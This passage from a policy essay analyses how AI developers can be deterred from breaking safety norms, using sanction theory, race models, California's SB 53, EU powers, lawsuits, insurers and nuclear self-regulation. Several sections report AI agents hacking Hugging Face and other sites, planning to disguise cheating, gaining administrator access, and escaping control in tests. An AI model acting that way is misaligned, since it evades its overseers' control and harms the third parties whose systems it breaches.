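| 50% | $500 million | $250 million |
| 100% | $250 million | none |

The sanction has to be large enough to make up for the breaches that nobody catches. It has to be larger if outsiders sometimes penalise a developer that did nothing wrong, because a developer then gains less by complying. If the chance of a penalty is 25% after a breach and 5% without one, only the 20-point difference deters, so the payment has to be $1.25 billion to offset a $250 million gain from the breach.

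A very large penalty can exceed what a company is able to pay, and a mistaken penalty of $2.5 billion could ruin an honest one. Better inspection is often cheaper, since raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% cuts the penalty needed by four-fifths. But *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models users who decide whether to monitor AI developers, finds that unsafe development spreads if complying costs developers more than they expect to lose by being caught, even when users start out watching closely.

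### Short and harsh, then back to normal

A penalty can be severe and short or mild and long. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that n players in a repeated game need only n + 1 plans to sustain any cooperation that threats can support: one plan for cooperation and one for punishing each player. A player who departs from the current plan receives the same punishment whatever the departure was, and the punishment restarts if the player refuses to accept it. Players who fail to do their part in punishing someone else are punished under the same rule, which gives them a reason to carry out the punishment.

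In work on cartels, Abreu used a single period of ruinous competition followed by a return to the agreement, which economists call a stick-and-carrot scheme. It also works in the game between two developers. Suppose that after A drops its safeguard, A has to keep its safeguard for one round while B drops its own, and then both keep theirs again. A gains 2 points from its breach (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3), so the threat deters A if 3w ≥ 2, or w ≥ 2/3.

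A must also be willing to accept the punishment. If it drops its safeguard again, it gets 1 instead of 0, but the punishment then repeats in the next round, where it gets 0 instead of 3. A therefore accepts the punishment if 3w ≥ 1. B earns 5 while punishing, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. This helps because players may not carry out a punishment that also hurts them, as Farrell and Maskin (1989) warn in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*.

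Grim trigger deters developers who are slightly less patient, since it needs only w ≥ 1/2, but its punishment never ends. After one mistake, two developers using stick-and-carrot together lose 2 points in total, while two using grim trigger together lose 4 points in every later round.

Making a light penalty longer does not always make it strong enough. Suppose a penalty takes one point from A each round, starting in the next round. At w = 0.9, three rounds are enough to outweigh a gain of 2. At w = 0.6, even a permanent penalty is worth only 1.5 today, which is too little to outweigh that gain. A single loss of 4 in the next round is worth 2.4 today, which is enough. To deter an impatient developer, a penalty therefore has to come early. It should also end, because a developer under a permanent penalty has little reason to behave well.

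Abreu concluded that there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime", since a threat strong enough to stop the most tempting breach will stop the others. This holds when players see every breach and nobody errs. If errors occur, a maximum penalty for every slip would fall mostly on accidents. It would also give a developer that had skipped one test no reason to run the rest. In *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, Mailath, Nocke and White (2004) found that this reasoning can fail even in theory if players move one after another within a round, as developers do when one releases a model and the others react.

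### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty that is too small can be worse than none. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay when they were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. By comparison, a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

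In those six centres, late arrivals averaged 8 a week per centre before the fine and about 16 while it applied. The centres withdrew the fine at the start of week 17, and in the last four weeks the average was nearly 19. Lateness did not rise in the four centres that never had a fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The contract had not specified what would happen to parents who were often late, so parents may have feared something serious, such as losing their place. Once the centre announced a fine of 10 shekels, they could infer that this was the worst it would do. The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, but once there was a fine, they saw it as a service they could buy. Either way, withdrawing the fine did not restore their earlier beliefs.

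The study covered a minor offence that the centres always detected, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have worked. Later evidence is mixed. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, asked people how they would respond to fines for late collection and for tax offences. It found the usual effect, with respondents saying they would comply more under a fine and return to their old habits once it was gone, though people don't always do what they say in surveys. A French city that fined late parents saw the opposite of Haifa's result. It involved parents in designing the scheme, raised the fine with the length of the delay and the family's income, and could exclude a child as a last resort.

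A developer that gains $250 million from an early release would treat a $1 million fine as a small fee. Without the fine, it might have worried about how governments, customers and its own staff would react. If everyone considers the matter closed once it pays, the fine has made the breach less risky for the developer. A modest fine is therefore useful only as a first step, with the developer still required to run the test it skipped and facing a harsher penalty if it doesn't.

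The timing of a payment may also matter. *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants could take money from another person. They took less if they had to pay a fee beforehand, but an equal fine afterwards had no significant overall effect. This gives some support to asking developers to pay a deposit before a release and forfeit it if they break their commitments.

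### A race between safe and unsafe developers

Penalties meant to deter every breach can also deter risks worth taking. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when this happens. In its main short-race example, two teams race to complete 100 steps for a prize of 10,000. In each round, a team that plays safe pays a small cost and advances one step. A team that plays unsafe pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings. The probability of disaster rises in proportion to how often the team has played unsafe.

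Two safe teams share the prize after 100 rounds, which is worth 50 per round to each. If s is 1.5, two unsafe teams finish in two-thirds of that time, so each makes 75 per round before accounting for the risk of disaster. An unsafe team racing a safe one wins the whole prize. The table gives each team's average payoff per round, ignoring the small costs and revenues during the race.

| Risk of disaster if always unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
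|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

At a risk of 20%, playing unsafe is better for each team and for both together, because the prize comes sooner. At 50%, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 90%, a team whose rival plays safe does better by playing safe too.

The teams collectively do better by playing safe when the risk is above 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 here. To predict what they will do, Han and colleagues simulate a population in which players copy those who earn more. Safe play tends to spread if it earns more than unsafe play against an opponent equally likely to play either way, which requires a risk above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Individual and collective interests therefore conflict only when the risk is between about 0.33 and 0.78, so intervention is needed in the model only in that range.

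In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added players who always play safe and slow down any rival that has just played unsafe, which also slows them down somewhat. In practice, this could mean reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Punishment reduced unsafe play in the conflict range. But if it slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppressed unsafe play when the risk was low, where each team would have earned 60 by taking risks but only 50 by being careful.

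If a regulator knew the risk, it could avoid this by punishing only when the risk is above 33%. But regulators often learn how risky a new technology is only after people are using it widely. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the risk is unknown. In their model, rewarding safe teams by helping them move faster usually reduces unsafe behavior less than punishment does, but it doesn't discourage risk-taking when the risk is low.

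### Punishing only those who broke a pledge

Another way around the problem is to let developers choose whether to be subject to sanctions. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a race in which two teams can agree beforehand to play safe. The agreement holds only if both accept it, and only a team that accepts and then plays unsafe is punished. Teams that refuse can take risks without being punished, but most teams willing to commit will then play unsafe towards them.

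At a risk of 50%, two teams that keep their pledge get 50 each. A team that refuses to pledge faces a rival that also plays unsafe, and gets 37.5. A team that pledges and cheats would get 75, so the sanction has to remove that advantage. At a risk of 20%, both teams can refuse to pledge, play unsafe and get 60 each without being punished. In the simulations, teams that openly refused took over at low risk, and teams that pledged and punished cheats took over in the lower part of the conflict range. The pattern was similar when an outside institution did the punishing. Han (2022) compares the approaches in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* and finds that punishing pledge-breakers reduced unsafe play in the conflict range without suppressing it at low risk.

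One weakness of this result is how it handles firms that never pledge, such as DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. In the conflict range, refusing to pledge is unattractive only because the pledgers play unsafe in return. If they kept their safeguards regardless, as the public would want, a refuser would get 75 and they would get nothing. Something else, such as lost contracts or a legal minimum, would then have to discourage refusal. Teams in the model also can't withdraw from a pledge partway through, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

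Welfare in the model includes only the racers' earnings, so the low-risk range looks better than it would if harm to others were included. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe teams together earn 20 more per round than two safe ones. If a disaster also did 100 units of harm to the public, the expected harm of 20 would cancel that gain. For a disaster that kills people, even a very small risk could be too much, and punishing all unsafe conduct would make sense.

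The boundaries also depend on the number of teams and how far off the prize is. With five teams instead of two, the conflict range widens to between 0.33 and 0.94, because someone is more likely to play unsafe and win. If the prize is far off, income along the way matters more, and safe play does better without help. In the pledge model, teams can see who has cheated, but AI developers often can't.

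### Starting small and escalating

Communities that govern themselves seldom start with their harshest penalty. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations, and found that the lasting ones usually raised penalties with the seriousness and frequency of the offence. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules of the common land could demand money or saké. For worse offences, villagers could confiscate the offender's harvest and tools, and eventually banish him. A mild first penalty shows the offender that people are watching, and reassures the others that they aren't the only ones obeying.

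Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a similar system for companies in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warnings, fines and prosecution to suspending or revoking a licence. The regulator spends most of its time on persuasion, which works because the company knows harsher penalties can follow.

The mild fine in Haifa backfired, but it stayed at 10 shekels however often a parent was late. If penalties rise with each offence, an offender has no reason to assume that the first penalty is also the worst.

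Graduated penalties deter first breaches less well, because a developer may profit from its first breach if the penalty is small. The developer should therefore give up its gain from every breach, and only the penalty added to that should start low. The added penalty should rise steeply for a second unrelated breach, which is much stronger evidence of bad faith than the first. A developer that expects to win the race with a single breach will never face that higher penalty, so knowingly releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe should bring a severe penalty the first time.

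### Do most breaches need punishing at all?

Scholars of international treaties have debated this since the 1990s. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally mean to keep their treaties. They attributed failures to comply usually to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time it takes to change. Sanctions do little about any of these, so Chayes and Chayes recommended openness, help in settling disputes and technical assistance.

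George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments keep most treaties because most treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what its members do. Deeper agreements bring larger benefits, but they also increase the gain from cheating, so they need stronger enforcement. This is consistent with the deterrence condition, under which the penalty has to double when the gain doubles.

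The AI cases support both sides. Ambiguous wording was at least part of the dispute over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic's missing filters look like poor management. A clearer rule or a regular check would have helped more than a fine in either case. But xAI knew its limit and its model's score, and needed no help understanding them. Developers have also found it much easier to publish safety frameworks than to promise to stop work whatever their rivals do, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted. A rule that requires a developer to give up months of lead will probably need a penalty, while better wording and technical help may be enough for a rule that requires only a report.

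### Why rivals should not answer in kind

A developer that drops its safeguards in response to a rival's breach increases the danger to the public, and the danger grows with each developer that does the same. Suppose each unguarded model has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. If twelve developers drop their safeguards, the risk of at least one disaster is about 22%. The original offender loses some of its commercial advantage, but the public bears most of the added danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes an anonymous expert who describes the developers' incentives as "privatized profits but socialized harms".

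*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, notes that competition alone can also lead rivals to follow a laboratory that weakens its standards. Han and colleagues found that adding players who used tit for tat, which copies the rival's last move, did not make short races any safer. The unsafe team is half a step ahead after the first round, and both teams then move at the same speed, so the copier adopts unsafe methods and still loses.

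*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants played an AI race game and risked losing their own earnings. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often they played unsafe, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Participants did copy their opponents. In an unplanned analysis, the odds of a participant playing unsafe were nearly twice as high after the opponent had just done so. Participants who fell behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

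If companies behave the same way, a sanction that slows a developer down could make it more reckless while it tries to catch up. Whoever imposes a delay should therefore also check the developer's safeguards during the delay and for some time afterwards.

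## Who can punish an AI developer

An enforcer has to know about the breach, be able to punish the developer for it, and be willing to do so. Few possible enforcers meet all three conditions. California can fine a developer but sees little of its work. The developer's own engineers see a great deal of that work but have almost no power to punish the company. Rivals understand the technology better than any official, but the law limits what they can do together.

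### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it would turn the developers' voluntary commitments into law and establish "a level playing field". A developer risks less by keeping a safeguard if its rivals are also required to keep theirs.

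In California, an AI developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

The state depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions for enforcement. A California State Assembly analysis from July 2025 describes a draft that would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their own frameworks. Legislators removed that requirement, and by September another Assembly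 analysis called the bill "a very light-touch approach". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying.

Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap, but late amendments narrowed the group the law protects to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer outside the safety team who notices that a filter is off may have to rely on more general employment law. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that she can win only a court order and lawyers' fees. Someone who gives up a well-paid career to report a breach may therefore get no compensation.

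The fine is tiny for the companies it is aimed at. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, about every eight minutes. If a developer gained $250 million by skipping a test, it would take 250 maximum fines to cancel the gain if the state caught every breach, and 1,000 if the state caught a quarter of them. The total would also depend on how a court counted violations, because the law does not specify whether a safeguard that is missing for 100 days is one violation or 100.

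### The incident that the law missed

Neither OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face nor the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta triggered California's SB 53. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents in OpenAI's July incident had planned to disguise their cheating, so it arguably came close to meeting the deception part of the definition. The state nevertheless said the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

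In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the AI law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major developer to request changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information.

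That definition would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but apparently not what happened next, when agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research cluster. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls. This would clearly have helped OpenAI commercially, since it was already paying for new monitoring and its competitors would have had to pay too. The request was still useful, because a rule that covers every developer removes the excuse that a rival isn't following it.

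The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a guide to putting the law into practice in November. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend its basic design, under which companies devise their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. They want California to:

- build up the supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models;
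- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

They also say that some choices that seem minor are important, including which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort incoming reports. A vague framework gives officials little to enforce, however large the fine. Expertise is also scarce. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

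### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and supports their emphasis on transparency, arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules.

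The European Union can do much more under its AI Act. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. If the chance of receiving that fine were above about 12%, the expected fine would exceed a gain of $250 million from breaking the norm.

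The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Signatories have five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was injured. It is less clear what they must do when the model involved has never been on the European market.

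The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, and its investigations of technology companies have usually taken years. Developers therefore have little evidence of how strictly it will use that power.

American states could also lose some of their power to punish developers. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 was still in force in early December 2026. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported in October that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory framework from the White House. If Congress replaced the state laws with a similar framework, companies would still have duties on paper, but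 one of the few bodies able to enforce them would lose that power.

### Suing over broken promises

California's most serious action so far relies on much older law. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July intrusion, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can sue a company for misleading people about its safety. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive in the complaint (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major developer had identified.

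The state wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order changing how OpenAI works. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation. That amount is even smaller than SB 53's maximum, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

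An investigation also lets the state demand records. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced such a demand at the end of September. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but had made only 27 of them public, according to Xinhua. The state still considers OpenAI's answers inadequate, saying the company supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

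Other officials have used similar laws over different harms. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida announced a suit accusing the company of hiding ChatGPT's risks from the public. By November at least eight states were suing over harm to the chatbot's users. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive claims, and Duball mentions reports that it was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company violates that order.

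Lawsuits for deception give developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague, so these suits work best alongside a law that sets a minimum for what developers must promise.

Private groups can also sue. On 12 November four advocacy groups asked a court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that now run xAI from developing more advanced models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups argue that none of the five has a realistic plan for controlling its systems. If they are right, a general halt would protect the public. But it would treat developers that kept their promises the same as those that broke them, so none would have a reason to behave better than the others.

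### Why rivals leave the punishing to each other

A single rival can sometimes punish a developer. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken Anthropic's terms of use. It offered to keep access open for safety evaluations. That dispute was commercial, but a developer could also cut off a rival's access over a safety breach while keeping its own safeguards in place.

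Punishing a rival usually hurts the punisher, while everyone else shares the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer breaks a norm and any of its eleven rivals could punish it by refusing to sell it a useful service. The rival that refused would lose 3 units, but by deterring later breaches it would give each of the eleven a benefit worth 1. Together they would gain 11 and lose 3, but the one that refused would lose 3 and gain only 1, so each would prefer to let another do it. In Abreu's theory of repeated games, players solve this by punishing anyone who fails to punish, but AI developers would need to know who had failed to act and agree on what each was supposed to do.

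Developers could instead share the cost. Split eleven ways, it comes to about 0.27 each, well below the benefit of 1. The Frontier Model Forum would be the natural place to arrange this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. Its members study safety practices together, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A member could use that agreement to warn the others about a breach. However, the Forum has not published a schedule of penalties, and it could not expel xAI or DeepSeek because they were not among those members.

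Competition law makes it risky for AI developers to jointly penalize a rival. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers who had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court held that the designers could not set up a private system to punish copying, even if the copying was wrong. In 1978 it rejected a claim by a society of engineers that its members had to avoid competing on price because cheap work would be unsafe. Courts would give much the same answer to AI developers who agreed to boycott a careless rival and cited public safety as their defense.

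The Court took a milder view of expulsion in 1985, in a case where a cooperative of office-supply retailers had expelled a member. It held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something the member needed to compete. The Forum would therefore face the least legal risk when expelling a company that lost little by leaving, but such an expulsion would barely punish the company. Trade associations still have some power to punish members. Britain's drug makers, for example, let their trade body suspend members that break its code. Developers can also publish common standards, share safety findings and report a breach to a regulator. For anything harsher, they would do better to ask a government to impose the penalty or to give them a legal exemption under public supervision.

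### Customers, investors and insurers

Customers can leave quickly, but they mostly judge a product by what it does for them. A business that buys a coding model can measure how well it codes, but it can't tell whether the developer ran every safety test. Large customers, such as banks and government departments, could make outside audits a condition of their contracts and cancel if the developer refused.

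Investors have more legal protection when a company sells shares to the public. They can sue if they lose money and the registration statement contains a materially misleading claim. Anthropic has filed a registration statement, so it could face expensive lawsuits if what it tells investors about risk is untrue. But shareholders can recover only their own losses, and they may object when a company delays a profitable model for safety.

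Insurers could be the most useful of these groups, since they can charge a careless developer more and insist on inspecting it. But they may not cover the largest risks. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the advocates' suit against the five companies, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Many insurers are withdrawing from smaller risks too. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from business liability policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect the developer for it.

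### Punished for keeping a limit

Customers can also pressure a developer to drop a safeguard. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. The contract was worth up to $200 million, 200 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

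The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in military work. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

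Anthropic's limits on military use were its own, not a norm that all developers shared. The government also had a respectable argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Even so, other developers could see that keeping a safety limit might hurt them more than breaking one. Some of the public took Anthropic's side, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps soon after the dispute became public, but each customer who switches apps can offset only a little of what a government can withhold.

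### Employees, watchdogs and scorecards

Employees can hurt a developer badly if enough of them act together. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. They were opposing the body responsible for overseeing the company, so employees do not always use their power to support oversight. Most also had a financial stake in the company's success. Companies can also discourage individual critics. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids a former employee from disparaging the company.

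Watchdogs cannot punish a developer, but they can inform those who can. A scorecard lets a customer or a recruit compare companies without reading hundreds of pages. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. There is little sign that such rankings change what companies do when a lot of money is at stake. The 2026 edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, even though the Institute had already graded them. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies with failing grades, did not answer the Institute's survey.

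From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of incident reports and whistleblowers' reports. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that both will be anonymised and aggregated. The summaries could show that a type of failure is becoming common, but customers could not use them to identify and avoid the company responsible.

### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Two older industries tried to police themselves after disasters. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical makers' trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code covering pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. Every member had to adopt it. But during the 1990s members reported on their own progress, no outsider checked them, and the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

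Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the result in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data on toxic releases from about 3,600 American facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies in Responsible Care started out dirtier than average for their industries and improved more slowly than companies outside it. King and Lenox concluded that poor performers could join for the programme's reputation and do little else.

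Companies chose whether to belong, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data missed. But a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this and found that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In separate work, they found that it cut accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. An accident damages the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If that explains the difference, AI developers might follow a code that carries no sanctions when it protects their own systems, and neglect it when the danger falls on others.

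America's nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes experts from other companies' plants spends about two weeks watching a plant at work, and INPO then grades it. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but at a private annual meeting chief executives learn how their plants compare. It shares its grades with the industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own, and a poor grade can raise a plant's premiums.

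| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | They report on themselves | Visiting teams with staff from other plants | No published system of checks |
| What a poor performer loses | Nothing formal | Standing among its peers, and money through its premiums | Nothing formal |
| Who can step in | Environmental regulators, but not to enforce the code | A regulator that can close the plant | Governments with mostly new and untested powers |

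Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the 1990s. The whole drop can't be attributed to INPO, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare against.

Peer pressure had its limits even here. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism carried far more weight after the shutdown. INPO sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's top two executives soon left.

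AI developers would find INPO's methods harder to adopt. Nuclear operators at the time sold electricity in separate territories, so a visitor from another company had little to gain from what they saw. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn valuable secrets, so the inspectors would have to come from somewhere other than rival developers. The operators also knew that one more meltdown could close all their plants. AI developers have less reason to fear that one company's accident would shut down the rest, since customers might move to a competitor.

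A mutual insurer could give developers a similar interest in each other's conduct. If the law required every frontier developer to carry insurance against incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and the developers owned the insurer together, each would help pay for the others' failures, so they would want the insurer to send in inspectors and charge careless members more. The insurer could not cover a catastrophe too large for the whole insurance industry, so a government would still need the power to stop a dangerous model.

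## Forgiveness: when to return to cooperation and when to refuse

After a breach, whether or not anyone has punished it, a developer's rivals, customers and government have to decide whether to deal with it as before. They forgive the developer if they return to cooperation without imposing the full penalty they could have imposed. Several other responses look the same from outside. Suppose a restaurant has served meat that it kept too warm, and a regular customer is back a week later. Her return could mean that:

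- she has excused the owner, because a faulty thermometer misled him and he had no way of knowing;
- she has forgotten the incident;
- she condones it, because she doesn't think warm meat matters much;
- she has forgiven him, because she still thinks he was to blame but has decided to come back anyway.

Only an official can grant a pardon, as the council would by cancelling the owner's fine. If the council never got round to fining him, it has failed to punish him rather than pardoned him.

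The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* reports that most philosophers think a person who forgives still judges the act wrong and the wrongdoer without a good excuse. If rivals excuse xAI's release of a model that exceeded its dishonesty limit because they think the limit was never meant for coding models, they accept a narrower rule. If they forgive the release instead, the rule stays the same, and the next model over the limit is a second breach.

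Philosophers often say that forgiving means giving up resentment, an idea that is hard to apply to a company. Most also think a person can forgive someone and still punish them, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* (2020) notes, and can forgive them without resuming the relationship. Rivals that start cooperating again are therefore doing something closer to what philosophers call reconciliation.

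### Who can forgive a risk to the public?

If one person owes another money, a neighbour can't cancel the debt. Many philosophers think that, in the same way, only the victim of a wrong has the standing to forgive it. But people sometimes talk about forgiving wrongs done to others. Chaplin, in *Taking it Personally*, gives the example of a speaker who says she may be unable to forgive a woman for what the woman did to the speaker's brother. Some philosophers accept such cases because the speaker has a close tie to the victim.

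When one developer drops a safeguard, its rival loses ground and can forgive that loss, but it can't forgive on behalf of the public, which bears much of the danger. The public has no way to decide collectively whether to forgive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a view that a group with a decision-making structure, such as a government or a company, can forgive, while a loosely connected population can't. An elected government is the best available proxy for the public, but only for its own. When OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare statistics site, for example, the American government couldn't speak for the Australians affected.

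Each party should forgive only what the developer owes to it. Hugging Face can drop its own complaint against OpenAI, but not RubyGems's. Rivals can resume sharing research with a developer, but they shouldn't be able to excuse it from a test that protects the public. Otherwise two careless developers could forgive each other after every breach and save the cost of their safeguards.

### How much forgiveness a rival can afford

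Two developers playing tit for tat can't recover from a single mistake. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that some unconditional generosity solves this problem. A player using generous tit for tat always cooperates after the other side cooperates. After a defection, it cooperates with probability q and retaliates otherwise.

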